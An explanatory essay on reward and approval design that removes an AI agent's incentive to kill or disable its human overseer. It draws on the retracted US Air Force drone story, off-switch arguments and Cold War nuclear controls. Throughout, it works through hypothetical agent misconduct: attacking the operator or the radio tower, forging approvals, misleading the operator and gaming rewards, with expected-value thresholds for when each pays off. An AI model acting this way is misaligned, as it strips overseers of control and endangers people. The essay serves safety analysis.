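# How to design rewards and vetoes so that an AI agent gains nothing by killing or disabling its human overseer

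## The story of the drone that killed its operator, and what it assumes

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses its own actions, one after another, to pursue a goal set by its designers. Its overseer is the person who can permit, refuse or stop those actions. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries things, receives a score for each result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. If the score depends only on results, and the overseer can only prevent some of those results, then every intervention lowers the agent's score. An agent that could get rid of its overseer would score higher by doing so.

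Computer scientists have argued about versions of this problem, and about how to remove the incentive, since at least 2008. The best-known illustration is a drone story that a US Air Force colonel told in London in May 2023 and took back in early June.

### What Hamilton said, and what he took back

The colonel was Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He spoke at a summit on future air and space combat that the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held in London on 23 and 24 May. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote up the talks for the Society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. They noted that Hamilton had helped to develop a life-saving system for F-16 fighters, which pilots had resisted because it took control of the aircraft. He warned the audience that AI is easy to deceive and finds highly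 unexpected strategies for reaching its goal.

The drone was his example of such a strategy. In what the write-up called a simulated test, the drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final "go/no go". The drone earned points by destroying sites. Sometimes it identified a site correctly but the operator told it not to attack, which kept it from earning those points. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. The trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator. It began destroying the communication tower that carried the operator's orders, which the penalty did not cover.

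The story spread quickly on social media and in the press. On 2 June the Society added a correction to its article, which Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* printed in full. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke", that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had tested no weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek also denied that the service had run any such simulation and called Hamilton's remarks "anecdotal", according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). PolitiFact's fact-check *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) rated the claim that a drone had done these things False.

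Hamilton's retraction settles the matter about as well as anything could, because he headed the operations group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and withdrew the story in his own name. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* had pointed out that a headquarters press office might know little about an obscure virtual test at that base.

Hamilton still stood by the story's lesson, telling the Society that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome". Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*, 2023) that he did not think it could have happened the way Hamilton described it. Neither man had experimental evidence, so the story doesn't show how trained drones behave.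 Its value lies in its reasoning, which anyone can check.

### Reward, policy and the meaning of silence

*Reward* is the number that training pushes a learning agent to maximize over time; in Hamilton's story, it is the points. A *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. A drone's policy might pair "missile site in view, no word from the operator" with "fire". Training produces that pairing, without anyone writing it by hand, by strengthening whatever choices led to more reward.

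The results of an action are rarely certain, so training favours policies with a high *expected score*, the average score over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If a successful shot earns 10 points and the operator permits seven shots in ten, a site the drone has just found has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points.

The overseer of a weapon is usually called the *operator*. Military writers distinguish between an operator *in the loop*, who authorises each use of force, and an operator *on the loop*, who supervises and can override a weapon that acts by itself.

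Official categories do not match these phrases exactly. The Pentagon's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. It classes a weapon as autonomous if, once active, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and the definition expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text had dropped the word "human" before "operator", though it still defines an operator as a person. The wording may change again, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The following month, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions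 Don’t Need an Overhaul* said that people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised".

The drone story depends on what the agent does when it receives no answer from its operator. Under a *veto-only* design, the agent acts unless the operator says no, so silence counts as permission. An *approval-required* design treats silence as refusal, because the agent cannot act until the operator says yes. Veto-only designs normally go with a human "on the loop" and approval-required designs with a human "in the loop", but those phrases describe the job of an operator who is alive and connected. The design terms also cover what happens after the operator is dead or the radio has failed. Both designs can apply in turn to a single shot. If an operator approves an attack and can still call it off, the weapon is under a veto-only design from the approval until it fires.

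Hamilton's account blurs the two designs. A final "go/no go" from a human, and an operator who "would say yes, kill that threat", both sound as if the drone needed approval to strike. But a drone that needs approval gains nothing by killing the only person who can approve. The War Zone asked whether a system that needed human input before a strike had somehow been free to rewrite its own parameters. Nothing in the story suggests that it was. The simpler reading, and the only one on which the plot works, is that the imagined drone could fire unless someone told it not to.

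### Ten targets and three refusals

A simplified example, in which the drone never misses, shows exactly how large the incentive is. The drone finds 10 targets on a mission. It earns 10 points for each one it destroys and nothing for anything else. The operator refuses to approve strikes on 3 of them.

Under a veto-only design, the drone destroys 7 of the 10 targets with the operator in place and scores 70. With the operator gone, no refusals arrive and silence counts as permission, so the drone destroys all 10 and scores 100, a gain of 30 points from removing the operator.

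In general, if the drone finds *n* targets, the operator refuses *k* of them, and each is worth *r* points, the drone scores (*n* − *k*)*r* with the operator and *nr* without. It therefore gains *kr* by removing the operator, an amount that depends on the number of refusals but not on the total number of targets. The drone has no reason to attack an operator who refuses nothing, and twice as much reason to attack one who refuses 6 targets as one who refuses 3. This is a bad property for a safeguard, because the more the operator uses the veto, the more the drone gains by attacking.

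The 30 points do not reflect the operator's reasons for refusing. Perhaps one site stood next to a hospital, another was a decoy and the third belonged to an ally. The score counts only destroyed targets, so all three refusals count purely as losses.

Suppose attacking the operator takes time in which the drone could have earned 10 points, and succeeds with probability *q*, with everything going on as before if it fails. With 3 refusals still to come, the expected gain is 30*q* − 10, which is positive whenever *q* is greater than one third. With only one refusal to come, the gain is 10*q* − 10, which is never positive. Once the operator has refused all 3 targets and the drone has flown out of reach of them, killing the operator earns nothing. Hamilton's version reads like retaliation, but the drone gains only by preventing future refusals, which it must in some sense anticipate.

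### What the attack depends on

The story depends on several conditions, one of which is that silence counts as permission. If any of the others is removed, the 30 points may still be available, but the drone will not earn them by killing anyone.

The story assumes that the drone can fire on its own side. The War Zone asked why the imagined trainers had deducted points for attacking friendly forces when they could have prevented such attacks with geofencing, a software boundary on where a vehicle may go or shoot. A geofence is a form of *interlock*, a device or separate program that physically prevents an action until some condition is met, whatever the agent has learned. It is a good question, and it shows how odd the imagined engineering was. But an interlock around the operator would not have protected the tower unless it covered the tower too. The War Zone also suggested a separate remote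 kill switch that could shut off weapons, propulsion or sensors. Killing the operator would leave no one to use the switch if the operator held it, and giving it to a second person would put another obstacle between the drone and its points.

The agent also has to look far enough ahead. Killing the operator earns no points in itself and takes some time, so an agent that chose each action for its immediate reward would never do it. Reinforcement learning does generally count later rewards, since most useful tasks require actions that are rewarded only later, but the designers choose how much weight those rewards get.

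The story also assumes that the drone understands why it is being refused. Hamilton said that the system "started realizing" that its operator stood in the way. Read literally, this means the drone knew that the refusals continued because a particular person, in a particular place, was still alive. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a former soldier who played a large part in writing the Pentagon's early policy on autonomy, was sceptical of this. He told DefenseScoop that learning agents often do surprising things, but rarely through "some higher-level understanding". More often they take their directions literally or find a hack in the reward. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell so that it would never lose.

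Scharre's objection applies more to how Hamilton told the story than to the incentive. The Tetris program only had to stumble on pausing and score better afterwards, without understanding what losing is. A drone could in principle learn to attack its operator in the same way, without knowing that its target was a person or had been giving orders.

The remaining condition, that the drone discovers the attack during training, is the hardest to meet. A drone that learns by trial and error can learn only about actions it has tried, so it has to be able to try the attack in simulation. Somebody must have put the operator into the simulation as a destructible object with a position, and written the code so that refusals stop when that object is destroyed. A more ordinary simulation would feed in refusals as a signal with no physical source, and the drone would have nothing to shoot at. Even with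 a destructible operator, the drone would have to fire on it by chance, probably many times, before the higher scores shaped its policy. Shanahan argued that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this". That is hard to test from outside the Pentagon, but a killable operator would at least be conspicuous to anyone reviewing the simulator.

A system that already knows a good deal about people, radios and chains of command could work out the attack without first trying it by accident. Experiments could test whether any real system does this, but Hamilton's story cannot settle it.

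### The older argument from chess and coffee

The reasoning behind the story is at least fifteen years older than the story. In a March 2008 conference talk, whose transcript he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked his listeners to imagine a seemingly harmless robot whose only purpose is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so any action that leads to its shutdown scores very badly by its own standard. The robot will therefore act to prevent shutdown, without anyone having to give it a survival instinct.

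*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the argument to a sentence about a chess player that should keep itself from being turned off, and said that the same logic holds for "almost any simple goal". Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems. He also listed objections that audiences had raised over the years, including that he was treating machines as if they were human, and that the point held only for evolved or emotional creatures. These objections don't refute the argument, because it requires only a goal, a system that picks its actions by how well they serve that goal, and an off switch.

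Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the argument its most quoted form. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he described a robot whose sole instruction is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. This extends the argument from the machine's survival to any human interference, so it covers Hamilton's drone, whose operator never threatened to switch it off and only took away some of its targets.

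*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, puts the point into algebra. It considers a robot that can either act at once or announce its plan and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot treats the human as something that lets the plan through with a fixed probability *p*. If the plan is worth *U* to the robot and being stopped is worth nothing, waiting has an expected value of *pU*, while acting at once is worth *U*. Waiting is therefore worse whenever *U* is positive and *p* is less than 1. With *U* = 10 and *p* = 0.7, the robot is in the drone's position, expecting 7 points per target with the operator and 10 without.

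The same paper records the opposite view, that a machine has no reason to resist the off switch unless someone programs it to preserve itself. This does not answer Omohundro, who derives the resistance from the machine's goal. A better objection is that real systems do not choose their actions by consequences in the way he describes. Omohundro expected powerful systems to end up doing so, because those that do not can be exploited. His example was a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who will waste time and energy going round in circles. He had in mind machines that inspect and improve their own code, which a drone with a fixed policy does not do. The drone is linked to the argument more directly, because its trainers deliberately push it towards a higher score. But a high score in training does not guarantee that the finished policy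 will go on seeking points by whatever means a new situation offers, and much of the dispute about real systems is over whether it will.

Omohundro did not conclude that people should stop building such machines, but he warned that simple fixes tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form, as happens in the story when the drone attacks the tower.

The proposed fixes differ over which of these conditions to remove. An interlock leaves the 30 points in place but removes the means of getting them. Changing what earns points aims to remove the 30 points themselves. Another group of researchers would keep the goal and adjust the score so that the agent expects the same total whether or not a human stops it. Russell would leave the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it learns from a refusal and has a reason to keep the person who refuses. The simplest change is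 to treat silence as a no. If the drone in the ten-target example cannot fire without a yes, killing the operator cuts its score from 70 to zero.

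## Requiring the operator's approval instead of allowing only a veto

As soon as Hamilton's story spread, readers objected in comment threads that a drone which needs its operator's approval has no reason to kill the operator.

While the operator is in place, the drone scores 70 points under either design, because the operator approves the same seven strikes that they would have let through under a veto. If the drone removes the operator, it gains 30 points under the veto-only design but loses 70 under the one that requires approval.

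In general, with *n* targets worth *r* points each and *k* refusals, the approval-required drone loses (*n* − *k*)*r* points by removing the operator, whereas the veto-only drone gains *kr*. Refusals still weaken the safeguard, since a drone whose operator refuses six targets loses only 40 points by removing the operator. But even if the operator refuses every target, the drone gains nothing by removing the operator.

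Requiring approval also protects the communication tower, which the trainers' penalty in Hamilton's story did not. A drone that needs approval earns no points if the operator, the tower, the radio or the power supply fails, so nobody has to list these failures in advance.

The US policy on autonomous weapons that dated from 2012 did not require a human in the loop for lethal force, though many people assume that American weapons already work this way. The War Zone's report on Hamilton stated that US policy would keep a human in the loop for lethal force for the foreseeable future. Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, made a similar claim in 2021, when the 2012 policy was still in force. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says of Pelini, "He is simply wrong." Designers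 and commanders therefore choose whether to require approval, and they can choose a weak or a strong form of it.

### A rule about points or a lock on the weapon

One way to require approval is to reward the drone with 10 points for an approved hit and nothing for an unapproved one. The other is an interlock, which keeps the firing circuit open until a signal arrives from the operator. In theory, the drone earns no points under either design once the operator is dead.

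The reward rule is the weaker of the two because reward shapes the policy only during training. Suppose the simulated operator was always alive and the drone always waited for approval. Every hit in training was then approved and earned 10 points. A policy that seeks approved hits and a policy that seeks any hits would have behaved and scored identically, so training could not have favoured one over the other. They differ only when the drone gets a chance to hit something without approval, which may first happen in the field, where hits are not scored.

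In the example, a drone that has learned to seek hits for their own sake can make ten hits whatever the operator says. It doesn't need to kill the operator, because the operator's refusal only withholds points and doesn't stop the missile. If the operator also has a switch that can stop the missile, the drone gains three extra hits by removing the operator, so it has the same incentive as in the veto-only design.

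Trainers could let the simulated drone fire without approval and give it no reward when it does. But firing at a refused target would then earn the same zero reward as leaving it alone, so only wasted time, ammunition and similar side effects would discourage firing. A penalty for unapproved hits would let training discourage them directly, though only in the kinds of situations the simulator included.

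With an interlock, the weapon cannot fire without the operator's signal, so after the operator's death the drone can get neither hits nor points, whichever it learned to seek. This is the best argument for requiring approval, but it holds only if the drone cannot tamper with the interlock or bypass it. If the drone can alter the software that checks for the signal, or produce the signal itself, the interlock is only one more obstacle between the drone and its targets.

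*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the US Department of Defense directive that governs autonomous weapons, calls for appropriate anti-tamper mechanisms in hardware and software. The clause addresses unintended engagements and interference by unauthorised parties. Designers would also have to guard against interference from a more unusual source, the weapon's own policy.

### Other ways to get a yes

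Locking the weapon until the operator approves a strike gives the drone a reason to keep the operator alive, but no reason to respect the operator's judgement. The drone would still earn 30 points for the three refused targets if it could get approval for them.

The drone might forge the approval. Suppose forging succeeds with probability *q* and lets the drone attack all ten targets, while failure disables the weapon and leaves the drone with a score of zero. Forging then has an expected score of 100*q*, against 70 for waiting, so the drone gains by forging when *q* is greater than 0.7. This threshold equals the share of targets that the operator approves, so it rises to 90% with an operator who approves nine in ten and falls to 30% with one who approves three in ten.

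The result depends heavily on what the drone loses if a forgery fails. If it loses nothing and can go back to collecting genuine approvals, its expected score is 100*q* + 70(1 − *q*), which is higher than 70 for any *q* above zero. A lock that jams on a false signal also takes nothing from the drone once it has destroyed its seven approved targets, because no more approvals are coming. To deter a forgery at that stage, a failed attempt would have to cancel the points already earned.

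The drone could also manipulate the operator into approving more targets. Raising the number of approvals from seven to nine would earn it 20 points, and much of what the operator knows about a target may come from the drone's own sensors and reports. The drone could overstate the threat or leave out a hospital next door to win an approval that the operator would otherwise refuse. It could also pressure the operator by asking repeatedly about a target they have already refused. An interlock doesn't prevent this, because the operator really does give the signal.

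The main deterrent to deceiving the operator is the risk of being caught. Suppose the operator catches the deception with probability *d* before the first shot and then approves nothing for the rest of the mission. Misleading the operator then has an expected score of 90(1 − *d*), which exceeds 70 whenever *d* is below 2/9, or about 22%. Checking one report in ten against an independent source would not be enough. Changing the rewards can also change which order the drone tries to get from the operator. A commenter in the Boing Boing thread *In simulation, AI-enabled drone kills its human operators* observed that a drone rewarded equally for obeying either order would do best to talk the operator into "don't kill", because that is less work.

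The zero for a dead operator also assumes that nobody takes over. A force that expects casualties will want a second person ready to give approvals, and if that person is more compliant, the drone can again gain by killing the first operator. If the successor would approve all ten targets and takes over with probability *s*, the drone expects 100*s*, so it gains whenever *s* is greater than 0.7. A successor who applies the same standards as the first operator removes the gain, because 70*s* can never exceed 70. That may be hard to guarantee when the successor has just lost a colleague to what looks like enemy fire.

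### Calling off an approved attack

Some readers thought the drone in Hamilton's story already had approval to strike when the operator tried to withdraw it. That reading fits his phrase "go/no go" better than a pure veto does. It also shows a gap in the argument for requiring approval, because an operator who can cancel an approval still has a veto.

Suppose the drone is approaching the last target that it expects the operator to approve, and there is a 10% chance that the operator will call off the attack. The target is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points on average with the operator in place, but the full 10 if the operator is gone, because nobody can cancel. The drone therefore gains one point by removing the operator. It loses no later points, because it has no more approvals to lose and no more targets to miss while it attacks the operator.

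Earlier in the mission, the drone would lose points by killing the operator. If it has just received the first of seven approvals, and each approved target carries the same 10% risk, killing the operator gains one point on this target but forfeits six others worth 9 points each. The incentive to kill is therefore small and exists only at the end of the mission, but requiring approval was supposed to eliminate it.

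Designers can narrow the gap by making each approval expire after a short time, so that the operator has to keep renewing it until the drone fires. If the operator dies during the drone's approach to the last target, the approval expires and the weapon locks. The drone would then lose 9 points by killing the operator, instead of gaining 1.

Whether lapsing approval works depends on how long each approval lasts and who renews it. If the 10% chance of an abort is spread evenly over a ten-minute approach and the operator renews every minute, a drone that attacks the operator just after the last renewal escapes a 1% chance of an abort and gains a tenth of a point. If a single approval covers all ten minutes, the drone gains the full point as before. A transmitter that repeats the approval automatically will keep doing so after the operator is dead, so the operator's silence again counts as permission.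 Each renewal therefore has to be the operator's own action, although an operator who must press a button every minute may soon press it without looking.

The scope of each approval also matters. With blanket approval, the operator permits a whole list of targets or everything in an area. If the operator approves all ten sites at the start and then decides to call off three after a closer look, the drone has the same incentive to disable the operator as in the veto-only design. Per-target approval limits this incentive to one target at a time, and time-limited approval limits it to the interval between renewals.

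| Arrangement | Score with the operator | Score without | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto only, ten targets | 70 | 100 | +30 |
| One yes for all ten, three called off later | 70 | 100 | +30 |
| A separate yes for each of ten targets, no aborts | 70 | 0 | −70 |
| Last approved target, yes stands unless cancelled | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| Last approved target, yes lapses unless renewed | 9 | 0 | −9 |

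American policy already contains a loose version of lapsing approval. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), an autonomous weapon should complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. In his annotations to the directive, Scharre (2023) pointed out that the 2012 version limited only the duration, while the new one adds geography and leaves room for other constraints. He also noted that the requirement is now softer, because the Pentagon's measures once had to "ensure" this behavior and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" in it. The clause sets no maximum duration, so a commander could satisfy it with a window of several hours, during which the operator would have only a veto.

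### Bombers that turned back unless told to go on

In the 1950s, the US Air Force had to decide whether bombers carrying nuclear weapons should continue until ordered to stop or wait for an order to proceed. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans et al., 1975), a history written for the Pentagon, traces the problem to shrinking warning times. Soviet missiles would arrive within minutes, and a decision to retaliate might take longer. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, might therefore have to launch its bombers before anyone had ordered a strike.

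The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, sent to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1958, described a "Fail Safe" concept under which bomber crews had orders before take-off to turn back at a set point on their route unless they received the "go" word. Under a veto-only design, the crews would have flown on to their targets unless recalled, so a crew that heard nothing would have dropped its bombs. The chief of staff told the Joint Chiefs that on 1 March he had instructed the Strategic Air Command to launch its alert force automatically under the Fail Safe concept in a defence emergency. He noted that missiles were unsuitable for this because nobody could turn them back.

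In tests, the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft. Under the Fail Safe procedure, the other 5% would have flown home even in a real war. If the bombers had instead needed a recall order to turn back, and it had reached the same share of them, 5% would have gone on to bomb the Soviet Union over a false alarm.

Nobody could count on the radios, either. In October 1957 General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, wrote that it would be "next to impossible" to redirect the force by high-frequency radio after launch. Wainstein and colleagues thought he was probably overstating his case, since he was asking for new equipment at the time. Even so, a commander with such doubts could hardly have relied on a recall order.

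The arrangement became known as "positive control". In an exercise in late 1958, nuclear-armed B-52s flew continuous patrols from Maine over Canada and Greenland. Headquarters sent them frequent radio messages that needed no answer, and a different form of message would have committed them to combat (Burr 2010, National Security Archive). A crew that received the order to attack still had to check it with base command, according to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*. A former B-52 crewman recalled in Air & Space Magazine that the route for his sortie included a "positive-control turnaround point".

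These were all rules, with no mechanism to enforce them. In 1963 and 1964 the Air Force made a film, *SAC Command Post*, to counter the portrayal of loose control in the novel *Fail-Safe* and Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, but apparently never showed it to the public. Burr warned viewers that the film glossed over how far bomber crews could have acted on their own. He quoted a memoir by the Air Force pilot Don Clawson, who wrote that the B-52 had no electronic interlock to stop its crew from arming and dropping the weapons. Clawson was amazed in retrospect that the system relied entirely on the crews' integrity.

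The chief of staff had promised the Joint Chiefs a launch "without the slightest risk" if the alert proved false. That promise was too strong because it assumed that every crew would obey. This was a reasonable assumption about officers whom the Air Force had trained to follow orders and did not pay for each bomb they dropped, but it would be much less reasonable about a drone whose training had rewarded it for every hit.

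### Locks that needed a code

The locks were developed in response to a different worry. By the late 1950s the United States was stationing nuclear weapons with NATO allies, and American officials feared that someone might use one without authority. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) gives an insider's account from Sandia, the laboratory that engineered much of the weapons' electrical hardware. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that could sit inside the weapon's case and close only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. Sandia had developed it as a safety component. Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory heard about it at a routine briefing in 1960. That December he travelled with members of Congress who were worried about custody of the weapons, and he realized the switch could address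 their concern.

High-level committees studied whether to put locks on nuclear weapons through 1961, and some of their studies recommended no hardware, on the ground that ordinary security was enough. The engineers had called the device a Prescribed Action Link, but the armed services insisted on *Permissive* Action Link. Stevens described this as a subtle but critical change in an argument between civilian and military interests. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy signed an order that made the locks national policy for American nuclear weapons supporting NATO. Sandia sent staff to Europe to help work out the procedures, and they met what Stevens called extreme resentment from some of the military.

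Modern nuclear forces have stricter controls than the B-52 of Clawson's day. Crews of land-based and submarine-launched missiles need a code from outside before they can launch, and strategic bombers have a pre-arming circuit that also needs one, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook. A separate safety switch blocks the path to detonation until it receives a unique pattern of pulses that signals human intent. Designers are not allowed to store that pattern in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The same rule would apply directly to an armed drone, which could not find its approval code by searching its own systems if the code were not stored there.

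The handbook also describes features that raise the penalty for a failed attempt. The safety switch locks in a safe condition if it receives a wrong pattern. Some weapons have a system that automatically destroys critical components when it senses someone trying to reach them. In the forgery example's terms, the code keeps *q* small and the lock-up reduces the score after a failure to zero. The engineers designed these features against lightning, crashes, thieves and disloyal soldiers. The drone would be a different threat because it would be on board, in working order, throughout the mission.

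### Never without authority, always when ordered

The Department of Defense requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the always/never rule. The "never" requirement would be easy to meet alone, because a weapon that could not detonate at all would satisfy it. But measures to prevent unauthorised use can also get in the way of authorised use, a dilemma that War on the Rocks credited the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming.

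At Sandia, the conflict was over when to close a switch. Stevens explained that safety required closing it as late as practicable, after the crew had irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, while control over use required closing it as soon as practicable after a valid order, so that the weapon was ready. His example was the B61-5, a nuclear bomb carried by ageing F-4 aircraft on alert for NATO, which lacked the equipment to send the safety signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to enter the signal at the same time as the use code. The Air Force instead bypassed the safety switch when loading the bomb, and so kept armed aircraft on peacetime alert without one of their two protections against accidental detonation. The switch worked, but it was inconvenient, and the people responsible for readiness had the authority to bypass it.

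The meaning of "positive control" has moved in the same direction. In the 1950s it meant that bombers would not attack without an order. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which examines a US Strategic Command instruction on testing, uses it to mean assurance that the weapons can always be used. Tests under the instruction measure the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to carry it out.

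The dilemma also arises when the operator has a successor. If only the president can authorise a nuclear strike, an enemy who kills the president may prevent retaliation. The Eisenhower administration responded by delegating some of the authority in advance for emergencies, which Burr called one of the most sensitive official secrets of the Cold War. That protects the "always" side, but it means that the president's death no longer guarantees that nobody will authorise a strike. Similarly, if a drone needs approval and a successor can give it, the operator's death no longer guarantees that the drone will go without approval.

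Approval is also weakest as a safeguard once fighting has begun. According to an article on limited nuclear strikes in War on the Rocks, the American system concentrates on preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons before the president has authorised any, and the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after the first authorised strike. Commanders need flexibility in war, which favours broad approvals given early. A drone's commander has the same reason to want blanket approval, but it brings back the agent's incentive to remove the operator.

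The drone's score would give its commander the same incentive. Suppose that 5% of the operator's messages fail to arrive. Under the approval-required design, each of the seven approvals has a 5% chance of going missing, so the expected score falls from 70 to 66.5. Under the veto-only design, each of the three refusals has that chance of going missing, so the expected score rises from 70 to 71.5, because the drone sometimes destroys something the operator tried to spare. Anyone who compares the two designs by points alone will conclude that requiring approval loses 3.5 points and that losing some vetoes slightly improves the drone's performance.

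## Paying for finding targets, hitting them or obeying orders

The veto does better in that comparison only because of what earns the points. That suggests a different explanation of Hamilton's story, in which the trainers rewarded the wrong thing and a better reward would remove the motive for the attack without any lock on the weapon. The ten-target example can test this. The design is still veto-only and the operator still refuses three targets, but the rule for earning points changes. At 10 points per hit, the drone gains 30 points by removing the operator.

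### Fining the drone for killing its operator

Hamilton's imagined trainers kept the points for hits and added a penalty for killing the operator. With a penalty of 20, the drone would still gain 10 points by killing the operator, and it would lose points only if the penalty were above 30. The penalty must exceed *kr*, the number of refusals times the value of a target, so it has to grow with the length of the mission. If the drone finds 100 targets and the operator refuses 30, killing the operator gains it 300 points, and a penalty of 50, which was enough on the short mission, is now too small. Trainers cannot know the number of refusals in advance, but they could set the penalty above the value of every target the drone might find. They could also cancel the whole score if the drone kills the operator, so that on the short mission it would get zero instead of 70.

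Getting the size of the penalty right doesn't protect the tower. Destroying the tower stops the refusals just as well, so the drone gains the full 30 points without a penalty. If the trainers then add a penalty for destroying the tower, the drone can break its own antenna or fly behind a hill where the radio doesn't reach. A penalty for any loss of contact would cover all of these, but it would also penalize the drone for enemy jamming and bad weather, and train it to stay close to the transmitter when the targets are somewhere else.

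In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this approach "patching". Someone notices bad behaviour and changes the reward so that the behaviour no longer earns any. They consider patching reasonable for most current systems. But it assumes that the overseer can recognise the bad behaviour, that designers can find a fix that leaves the agent usable, and that they can replace the agent before it does serious damage. Hamilton's trainers learned of each gap in the reward from an attack, which is tolerable only in a simulator.

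### Paying for reports

Another rule gives the drone 10 points for each target it reports and nothing for destroying targets. The drone reports all ten sites and scores 100, whether or not the operator forbids three of the strikes, so it gains nothing by removing the operator. It also has no reason to fire, or to aim well if it does. Someone else has to do the shooting, and if that is a second machine earning points for hits, the second machine would gain the 30 points by removing the operator.

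The drone can now earn points for false or duplicate reports. A tractor shed reported as a missile site is worth 10 points, and so is a second report of a site it has already found. Rewarding duplicates can also bring back the incentive to attack the operator. Suppose the drone earns points each time it passes a site that is still standing, and the operator sends other aircraft to destroy the sites it reports. Each strike then destroys a site the drone could have reported again, so the drone gains by removing an operator who orders strikes.

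The trainers could reward only reports that the operator confirms. Suppose the operator looks at the drone's images and confirms all ten sites as genuine, including the three that nobody may attack. The drone scores 100 points, but it would score nothing if it had killed the operator. However, this scheme rewards the drone for convincing the operator that a site is genuine, even when it isn't. If the drone sends five pictures of sheds, each taken from the angle that makes the shed look most like a launcher, and the operator confirms two of them, it earns 20 points for targets that do not exist. The drone also has no reason to look for genuine sites that are too well camouflaged for the operator to make out, because they earn nothing.

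Having someone else check the drone's reports later solves part of this problem. An analyst who has no contact with the drone might compare its reports with satellite images a week later and award 10 points for each true report, counting each site once. The drone then earns nothing by fooling or killing the operator.

The repair is slow and expensive. If the analyst can check only one report in five and counts the rest as true, a false report earns 10 points four times out of five, so it still gains points on average unless the penalty for a detected one exceeds 40. A penalty that large also discourages honest reports. If the analyst checks every report and deducts 40 points for a false one, the drone gains on average only by reporting sites it is more than 80% sure of, so it would leave out a probable missile site that a commander would want to know about. An aircraft may also bomb a site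 before the week is over, and the analyst may then be unable to tell what stood there.

| Rule for earning points | Gain from removing the operator | New wrong behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per hit | +30 | Attacks the operator to prevent refusals |
| 10 per hit, minus *P* for killing the operator | 30 − *P* | Attacks the tower instead, for +30 |
| 10 per target reported | 0 | Files false and duplicate reports |
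| 10 per report the operator confirms | −100 | Misleads the operator and skips targets that are hard to recognise |
| 10 per report that a later check finds true | 0 | Leaves out doubtful targets and influences what the checker will see |

The two zeros in the table hold only if the operator's orders affect strikes and nothing else. Suppose the operator can also call the drone home, and is about to do so with two sites still to find. The drone would lose 20 points under either of those rules, and it could keep them by removing the operator. Changing what earns points has moved the incentive from refusals to recalls. The incentive disappears completely only if the operator cannot interrupt anything that earns the drone points, which would leave little oversight. Trainers could also give the drone points for each refusal or recall it obeys, which is the crudest way of making it indifferent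 to being stopped.

### Following the letter of the score

Filing duplicate reports is an example of *specification gaming*, in which an agent scores well by following a rule literally while defeating its purpose. Researchers also call this reward hacking, though some use that term more broadly.

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described what is now a classic example, an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and went round in circles hitting them. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, but it scored more than human players typically did. The drone would be doing the same thing if it earned points by reporting the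 same three sites over and over.

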